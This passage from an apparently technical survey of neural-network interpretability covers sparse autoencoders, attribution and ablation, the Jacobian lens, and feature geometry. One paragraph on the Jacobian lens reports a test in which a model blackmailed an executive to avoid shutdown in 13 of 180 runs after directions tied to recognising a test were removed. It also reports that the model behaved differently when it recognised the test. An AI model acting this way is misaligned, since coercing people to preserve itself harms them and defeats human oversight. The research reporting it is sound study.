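Larger dictionaries also contain latents that combine simpler ones. Suppose each input shows a red, green or blue shape that is a circle, square or triangle. Six latents can describe every input, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, the usual penalty adds up to 2. A single "blue square" latent along the diagonal between them needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. A larger dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by replacing simple features with combinations.

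This argument seems to conflict with Gorton's result, in which a stronger sparsity penalty weakened the double-curve latent. The results may differ because of how often the features occur together. A coloured shape always has both a colour and a shape, so one combined latent can replace two active ones. If the two curve orientations rarely occur at the same place, a combined latent doesn't reduce the number of active latents, and separate latents describe each curve more accurately.

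Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to look for latents that combine several directions. This meta-SAE rebuilt 49,152 latents from 2,304 directions, using about four for each. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 latents, a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

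The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so its own directions leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Those directions may not be atomic either, since a still smaller SAE might divide them again. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, compare the size of a dictionary to the resolution of a physical description. A coarse dictionary may have one latent for scientists, while a finer one may have separate latents for Einstein and Turing. In their view, neither description is the correct one, but a good tool should stop at the finest distinctions the network has learned. They propose a research programme to find that point but do not yet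 have a method.

### Attempts to make latents more reliable

One remedy is to build each dictionary direction as a weighted average of real activation vectors, as *Archetypal SAE* does. A relaxed version permits small departures from these averages. A direction built in this way can keep a large component from its random start only if real activations contain that component, so different runs should produce more similar directions. For pictures of rabbits, the relaxed version found separate concepts for ears, face, body and paws, which were finer and more structured than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. A possible drawback is that if two features always occur together in the data, no average of real activations can isolate either one.

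Another approach is to train two SAEs with different seeds at the same time and reward agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose cite a 2024 study in which this improved TopK SAEs. Agreement can still come from a shared bias in the data or the design.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of unreliability, in which a latent that is active for a sentence becomes inactive when the sentence is reworded. With TopK, this can happen even if the latent's score barely changes. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51. If a rewording lowers only the second score, by 0.02, the third latent becomes active in place of the second.

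In SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the rate at which rare latents stayed active under paraphrase fell from 64.5 percent with k = 32 to 49.7 percent with k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have made rare latents less reliable. The latents closest to the cutoff became inactive under paraphrase 94 percent of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1 percent.

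The researchers then added a training term that keeps the latents active for the original sentence ranked above their closest competitors for the paraphrase. On sentences not used to develop the method, this raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction. Some rare latents may correctly drop out because they represent a particular word or construction that the paraphrase removed. The training term makes latents more consistent across wordings, but this does not show whether the network uses them.

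## Directions chosen by their effect on the output

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and its loss doesn't measure their effect on the network's output. A latent can therefore be easy to name but have no effect on any later calculation. For example, a direction in one layer might track a photograph's brightness while every weight vector in the next layer is perpendicular to it. Its top images would show what it represents, but moving the activations along it would change nothing downstream.

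A direction can also affect the output without matching a clear concept. For example, a network might subtract some mixture of contrast and texture that no language has a word for before it compares two edges. In the CLIP dictionary described at the start, a quarter of the latents changed the output but had no clear concept. Researchers have to measure effects on the output to find directions like these.

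### Attribution and intervention

Attribution estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to a logit. It is the dot product of the activation vector h with the gradient of the logit, ∇S(c). For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1) and the gradient is (0, 2), the first neuron's attribution is 3 × 0 = 0 and the second's is 1 × 2 = 2, for a total of 2.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
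|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 has the higher activation but contributes nothing to the output, while neuron 2 contributes 2. Choosing the most active neuron to visualize would therefore miss neuron 2.

The contribution of a unit vector v is (h · v)(v · ∇S(c)). The direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 2.6 × 1.6 = 4.16, which is more than the whole layer's total of 2. The perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) contributes the remaining −1.8 × 1.2 = −2.16. Every set of perpendicular axes gives the same total but divides it differently. Attribution can rank directions found by another method, but it doesn't determine which set of axes to use.

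The second factor alone, v · ∇S(c), is the TCAV sensitivity described earlier. Attribution also accounts for how much of the concept is already present.

An intervention changes the activations and runs the rest of the network. To scale the component along v, a researcher replaces h with

h + (γ − 1)(h · v)v

where γ = 0 removes the component (often called ablation), γ = 0.5 halves it and γ = 2 doubles it. Steering instead adds a fixed amount, αv, whether or not the component was present. The effect is the change in the logit or in the model's behaviour.

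### When the linear estimate fails

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but removing a component is usually a large change. Suppose the logit in the example is min(2h₁, 2) + 2h₂, which a network can compute with a ReLU. At (3, 1) the gradient is still (0, 2) because the first term has reached its limit, so attribution gives neuron 1 no credit. Yet removing neuron 1 lowers the logit from 4 to 2, as much as removing neuron 2 does.

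Interventions can also miss activations that affect the output. If a logit depends on the larger of two activations and both are 3, removing either one alone doesn't change the logit, but removing both does.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first problem in DINOv3, an encoder that divides an image into patches and also computes one summary vector for the whole image. The researchers tried to raise latents of the summary vector by shifting the patch activations along the gradient. They measured the change inside the encoder, then turned the edited activations back into an image, encoded that image and measured again. In a second version, they built the shift from the decoder directions of 128 patch latents.

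| Shift | Size | Change inside the encoder | Change after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| Full gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 128 latents | 0.01 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| 128 latents | 0.03 | 91.1 | 31.9 |

If the effect were linear, tripling the shift would triple the change. Along the full gradient, the change inside the encoder less than doubled, and the change after re-encoding reversed sign. Part of that reversal comes from the image-generating model, which produced badly distorted images at the larger shift. With the 128 latents, the change after re-encoding roughly tripled.

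Gu and colleagues chose those latents by activation times gradient. When they used the gradient alone, 96 percent of the 128 latents they selected were inactive in the relevant part of the image, and steering with them was less stable. Latents with high attribution also changed the target far more than random active latents did (7.70 against 0.23 on average). Larger shifts explain some of that gap, but the effect per unit of shift was still several times as large.

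### Removing one unit at a time

Researchers disagreed about unit ablation in 2018. Morcos and colleagues had found that a unit's class selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it, or predicted it in the wrong direction. They concluded that finding the best input for a single unit might be misleading, which directly challenges feature visualization. They noted that they had measured only class selectivity, and that selectivity for features such as textures might behave differently.

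Two details weaken the challenge somewhat. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks came almost entirely from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. The result also depends on what counts as removing a unit. The researchers fixed units at zero throughout because fixing them at their average activation did more damage.

Their main finding was that networks that relied heavily on a few directions tended to generalize worse. Networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among the latter, those that generalized poorly also lost accuracy faster. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

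Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy.

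Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls caused a 50-point drop for the waterfall class. More than half the units in that layer each caused a drop of more than 10 points for at least one class when removed. Removing the five most important units for a class caused an average drop of about 28 points for that class, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest drop among 365 classes will look large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions from the same layer and taking the largest drop in the same way. These drops were smaller than those from removing units. Selectivity also predicted the largest drop well, although it predicted overall damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

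For visualization, the most useful result is that the damaged classes matched the units' top images. The waterfall unit, for example, mattered for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. This match was judged by eye, but a classifier given only a unit's scores on labelled concepts correctly predicted the worst-damaged class 39 percent of the time in networks it was not trained on.

Leavitt and Morcos's later finding that networks can do without selective units is compatible with this, because ablation only tests what a particular trained network relies on. A network that has a bed detector relies on it to recognize bedrooms, even if training could have produced an equally accurate network without one.

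### Building the effect into the dictionary

Ablation tests directions after someone has chosen them. Other methods make the effect part of the choice.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder architecture as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input x, whereas an SAE reconstructs x. Suppose x encodes a dog's breed and the photograph's brightness, and the layer ignores brightness. An SAE needs a latent for brightness to reconstruct x accurately, but such a latent wouldn't help a transcoder predict the layer's output. However, a transcoder is trained only to match that one layer's output, which later layers may ignore. It may also compute the right output in a different way than the layer does.

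Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which was expensive because every component was as large as the whole network. It also needed a good guess at how many components each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both requirements:

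1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of the form uvᵀ. A piece computes the score v · a of the incoming activation vector a and writes that multiple of u.
2. For each input, use a very small network to predict the piece's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, from its score.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, and run the whole network with these altered weights.
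4. Train the pieces and the predictors so that the output stays close to the original, the pieces add up to the original weights, and the values of g are as small as possible.

A piece stays intact when g = 1 and can shrink by any amount when g = 0, so it gets g = 0 only if the output doesn't depend on it.

Random multipliers make it possible to detect pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces write 5 and −5 to the same place. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant in a test that only removed them together. If the random multipliers are 0.3 and 0.8, the pieces add up to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 instead of 0, and the output changes.

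The method recovered the known mechanisms in five toy models, including two on which the earlier version had failed. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that larger networks will probably need more stable training. They also note that each piece belongs to a single layer, so someone has to group the pieces that work together. The right groups are obvious in toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the approach to small transformers.

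Each piece responds to a direction v, which can be visualized. Its causal importance measures how much that response matters on a given input. Selecting top images by causal importance would exclude those on which the piece is active but unnecessary, although nobody has tested whether this gives better pictures for an image classifier.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, choose directions by their effect on the words a model may go on to produce. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer of the residual stream:

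1. For a position in a text, compute the Jacobian. This is the matrix of derivatives of the final layer's activations, at that position and all later ones, with respect to the current layer's.
2. Average these matrices over positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply by the matrix W_U that turns final activations into logits. Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector of one token.

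The dot product of an activation vector with the J-lens vector for "spider" roughly measures how strongly the activation disposes the model to say "spider", now or later. The J-space is the set of all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

A J-lens vector is in effect an averaged gradient. If the gradient for "spider" is (1, 2) in one context and (1, −2) in another, the average is (1, 0), which keeps the effect the contexts share. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the average is the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. But (1, 0) is not the gradient in either context, and according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues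 (2026) analyse the lens as a linear approximation with a bias and propose a change that they report makes it better at reading intermediate concepts.

The method selects directions for their effect on words, so they are expected to affect words. Tests on concepts that the model uses but doesn't say are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

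They also tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. Without using the lens, they computed a direction for each unspoken concept from differences of average activations, much as the pattern directions described earlier are computed. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they held the concept's J-space components fixed. A method that selects high-variance directions, such as PCA, could easily miss the part that most affected the answers here.

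However, being readable was not enough. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language.

| Task, for a Spanish passage | "Spanish" readable in the lens | Effect of changing it to "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in the language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
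| Continue the passage | Yes | Still writes Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Still detects the inserted French |

The same direction in the same model has a clear name in all four tasks but affects the answer in only two, so whether the network uses the direction depends on the task. The model must also represent Spanish in some other way to continue writing it, and the lens doesn't find that representation.

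This gap is clearer with line lengths. The model broke lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke them. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Removing J-space content had uneven effects, as Zhou and colleagues had found for units. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step from near perfect to near zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Averaging the effect over ordinary text would have understated the damage.

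Removing directions can also expose behaviour that is otherwise absent. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it never did so in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it did so in 13 runs, and its output described the situation as a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent.

The researchers also compared J-lens vectors with random directions and with the directions that individual neurons write to. They fed single directions into the next block of hidden neurons and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The neurons' directions produced outputs about the same size as random ones. This is only a rough measure, because a direction on its own is an unnatural input, but it gives a reason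 to prefer J-lens vectors that doesn't depend on their names.

The J-lens's main restriction is that each of its vectors belongs to one token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no vector of its own, and a useful direction with no name cannot appear at all. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In some layers, the next block amplified certain SAE latents more strongly than J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

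### Reconstructions with less and more activation

An intervention can also help with naming. Gu and colleagues wanted to distinguish latents that are active on the same parts of the same photographs, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. Their method, RecSAEI, changes a latent and draws the result:

1. Find the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80 percent of the latent's activation in an image (at least four patches).
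2. In those patches, add (γ − 1)zw to the original activation vector, where z is the latent's activation and w its decoder direction.
3. Run the encoder's last layer, then use a separate decoder to turn the patch activations into an image.
4. Compare the images for reduced and increased activation.

Adding only the change avoids introducing the SAE's reconstruction errors. For one latent, the photographs that activated it most showed birds with pale tails, so it was unclear whether the latent responded to colour, pose or flight. Increasing the latent's activation turned the tail feathers white.

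To test whether such pictures help, the researchers used 1,000 latents for each combination of data set and encoder, with five pairs of new photographs per latent. The data sets NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the latent at least six times as strongly as the other. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the evidence for a latent and asked it to choose the photograph that activated the latent more strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

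| Data set and encoder | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and low-activation images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
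| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher with reconstructions than with top images alone in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, it was 3.3 points lower. With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points. The gains of 0.5 points could therefore be due to chance, but the pattern across the bird and car photographs probably isn't.

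Photographs with low activation helped more in every setting, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and they need no decoder or intervention. Adding reconstructions to these photographs still helped a little, again in seven of eight settings. However, reconstructions did not improve written descriptions when low-activation photographs were already available. In a smaller test with 200 latents, one-sentence descriptions scored 67.3 percent without reconstructions and 67.1 percent with them.

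The judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit. The occlusion experiments with MACO did show a benefit to people, but for optimized images. The test also didn't include reconstructions along random directions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the latent's own direction.

When the researchers encoded the reconstructions again, the latent's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, compared with about half by chance. A picture labelled "increased activation" may therefore activate the latent less. The figure was 87.0 percent for latents of the summary vector, which the researchers steered through many patch latents at once.

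## Meaningful structure that is not a single direction

All the methods so far, from single neurons to J-lens vectors, produce directions to visualize. They assume that a feature is one vector and that its strength is the length of the activation along that vector. If f is the direction for dogs, then 2f and 4f should both mean "dog", 4f more strongly. If a feature has some other shape, even a perfect picture of a direction would show only part of it.

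### The linear representation hypothesis

This assumption is half of the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims, that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation vector is a sparse sum of such features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

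There is good evidence that many features lie along lines. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theories, describes how Marks and Tegmark used a "truth direction" to tell true statements from false ones across many topics.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a formal version. It covers the last step of a language model, which turns a text x into a vector λ(x) and compares it with a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y:

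P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

It follows that

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man), and the differences for all other pairs of words that differ only in gender point in the same direction. That direction then predicts the odds for all these pairs, so it works as a linear classifier for gender. Park and colleagues prove this and a matching result for steering. Adding the right vector to λ(x) raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", because capitalization can vary independently of gender.

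"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. For each concept, it averages the differences between the vectors of paired words, leaving out one pair, then checks whether that pair's difference points the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs match the average much better than random pairs of words do. In one steering example, the most likely word after "Long live the" changes from "king" to "queen", and with a stronger push "king" drops out of the top five.

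### Why the usual dot product may mislead

The same formula implies that the model's output does not determine the angles between concepts. The output depends only on dot products between text vectors and word vectors. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles. The table gives an example in which A turns (a, b) into (a + b, b).

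| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Text vector | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Text · gender | 2 | 2 |
| Text · language | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between gender and language | 0 | 0.71 |

Both versions make the same predictions, so the training loss is no basis for choosing between them. But gender and language look unrelated in the first version and similar in the second.

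Park and colleagues propose choosing a measure of similarity under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product, and in their experiments they used

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. If that matrix is the identity in the original coordinates of the example, it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) in the new ones, and the causal inner product of gender and language is 0 in both. The formula is a form of whitening, like the one in the activation atlas.

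This choice is not unique, because the theory leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason. Most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new measure, as they predicted. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that the measure reflects meaning, especially since random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

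The argument also covers only the last step of the model. Godfrey and colleagues showed that a hidden layer followed by a ReLU allows far fewer changes of coordinates. Even there, rescaling the neurons can change the cosine between two directions without changing what the network computes. Methods that group or match directions by cosine similarity therefore depend on a choice of coordinates. Whether linear features exist may be less arbitrary. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, models with identical output probabilities either all have such linear properties or all lack them.

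### Other shapes for a feature

Each alternative to directions suggests a different set of pictures.

| View | What a feature is | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A vector whose length gives the strength | Inputs with the highest scores |
| Region | Activation vectors that later layers treat alike | Typical inputs from the region |
| Code | A vector that is either on or off | A sample of the inputs that turn it on |
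| Subspace | A plane or a larger flat space | Inputs from all parts of the space |
| Curved manifold | A curve or curved surface | Inputs at intervals along it |

### Regions, and why magnitude matters

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. Two neurons have up to four on/off combinations, each covering its own region of the input space. Within a region, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so it behaves like a linear network. These flat-sided regions are called polytopes. The list of which neurons are on identifies each polytope, and neighbouring polytopes usually differ in whether just one neuron is on.

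Crossing into another polytope can change what a direction means. Suppose an activation has length s along some direction, and later layers compute a cougar score of s and a cheetah score of 3 × ReLU(s − 4). At s = 2 the scores are 2 and 0, so the answer is "cougar". At s = 8 they are 8 and 12, so the answer is "cheetah", although the direction is the same. The answer can change only because of the constant −4, since doubling the input of a ReLU network without constants doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged.

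The researchers saw this change in InceptionV1 when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar. Optimized images often activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so they may show only what a direction means at that strength.

The researchers tested whether polytopes reflect meaning by counting how many later neurons switched on or off between two images' activation vectors, then dividing by the distance between the vectors. In a trained InceptionV1, this density was slightly but significantly lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

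Another test only partly supported the idea that boundaries mark where a direction loses its meaning. If they do, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries between the activation vector and the origin, but as they scaled activations up, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. The boundaries seem to mark the lower end of a direction's valid range but not the upper end.

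For a polysemantic unit such as unit 55, this view suggests showing the regions for cats and cars separately, since both have positive scores on the unit. The researchers grouped nearby activation vectors in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most groups had a single theme. This is weak evidence for polytopes specifically, because similar inputs usually have similar activations whatever the network does with them. The number of polytopes can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers had no method for breaking polytopes down into features that can be understood separately.

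### Codes that are on or off

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) discard the magnitude of a layer's activation vector. They replace the vector with the sum of the k vectors, or codes, that have the highest cosine similarity to it. For example, if k is 1 and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation vector (3, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89 with them, so the layer passes on (1, 0). It would pass on the same vector for (30, 10). The researchers then train the network further so it learns to work with this restriction.

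They first tried small transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Each layer's output had only 128 neurons, but the codes distinguished hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. When a code for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neuron at the same rate of detection. Replacing the codes in several layers with those for another state made the network predict as if the machine were in that other state.

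The restriction made the networks less accurate. The network they analysed made valid moves between states 64 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the original. Allowing 128 codes to be active at once raised this to 96 percent but made a layer's state harder to read. In a language model with 410 million weights, using eight codes per attention head reduced next-word accuracy from 50.5 to 46.7 percent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million weights.

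Codes make it simpler to choose examples, since an input either turns a code on or does not. A random sample of the inputs that turn a code on would also include the weaker cases that top images leave out. But the codes describe the retrained network, which may compute things differently from the original.

### Seven days on a circle

A cycle is the simplest feature that one direction cannot capture. For example, the seven days of the week can lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with day d at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

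| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The top examples for the first axis would be about Monday, with Tuesday and Sunday tied for second. A researcher would probably name the direction "Monday". On the second axis, Wednesday scores highest, then Tuesday and Thursday. Any other direction in the plane also has its highest scores in one part of the week, so no single set of top examples shows the cycle.

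The missing coordinate is also needed to calculate later days. Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the first axis, but two days after Tuesday is Thursday (−0.90), while two days after Sunday is Tuesday (0.62). No rule that uses only the first coordinate can give both answers. With two coordinates, moving two days forward is a rotation by about 103 degrees.

A plane of activations can contain several separate features instead of one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and dog breeds could be separate features that are active only one at a time. The circle is irreducible because its first coordinate restricts the second without determining it.

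To search for such features, they grouped SAE decoder directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on their measure of irreducibility. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component represented intensity, and the circle's radius changed with it, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

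They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the calculation, so finding a circle does not show that a model uses it. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activation. The plane from the SAE also worked in Mistral without being fitted to this task. At layer 8, it left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the original's, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted with labels. When both planes were used two layers earlier, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32,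 while the plane fitted with labels gave none.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they were unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### A ring or seven spokes

A circle can be drawn through the seven points for the days of the week, but the positions between those points may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Monday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

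They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation around it at constant speed. When they did this in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In layer 28, near the output, it changed more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported earlier. The regions where the output changed little also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

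Clock times moved activations along the curve by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving them the same distance along a separate direction for early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

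Sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations stayed near one day's spoke but moved towards the centre of the ring. When both days were equally likely, the distance from the centre was 21 to 27 percent smaller than for sentences that gave one definite day. Here the angle represents the day and the distance represents something like confidence, which fits the idea of a direction with a strength if both are measured from the centre of the ring.

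These results suggest visualizing examples from each spoke along with the arrangement of the spokes. An image optimized for a point halfway between two days could represent a state that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce, as can averaged vectors in an activation atlas. But days are discrete, so the results may not apply to colours or other continuous quantities. Logits for weekday names also account for part of the step-like pattern, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify activations that real inputs produce.

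### Landmarks in an image network

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 32,000 latents to study DINOv2, a vision transformer. The SAE explained more than 88 percent of the variance with eight latents active for each patch. Its directions were more similar to one another than random directions would be, and some pairs were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. A few latents for position were active in every image, contrary to the assumption of sparsity.

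Some of this structure could come from the method. The directions were averages of real activations, as in *Archetypal SAE*, so they would tend to share the stretched shape of the activation cloud. Fel and colleagues themselves suggest that an SAE places more directions where the activations vary most.

They also found a case where highlighted patches mislead. Several classes had an "Elsewhere" latent that was active on every part of the image except the object, but became inactive when the object was removed. For rabbits, the highlighted patches would show grass, although the latent depends on a rabbit elsewhere in the image.

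As an alternative to directions, Fel and colleagues propose that activations are sums of mixtures of landmarks, which they call archetypes. An attention head, a part of a transformer that combines information from different patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors. If its landmarks are (4, 0) for rabbits and (0, 4) for foxes, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give (3, 1). Other heads add mixtures for colour or position. The first head's most rabbit-like output is (4, 0), so an optimizer that pushes the activation to (8, 0) has gone beyond what the head can produce. This suggests making an image whose activation matches the landmark, rather than one with the largest possible dot product.

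Fel and colleagues emphasize that the evidence is preliminary. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAE, but each set of archetypes had to fit only one image, while the SAE's dictionary had to fit all of them. Straight lines between two patches' activations quickly left the range of real activations, whereas paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Those paths consist of steps between real activations, so they would stay fairly close in almost any data set. Fel and colleagues also prove that a layer's activations generally do not determine a unique set of landmarks. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose among the possible sets.

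### Directions as local approximations

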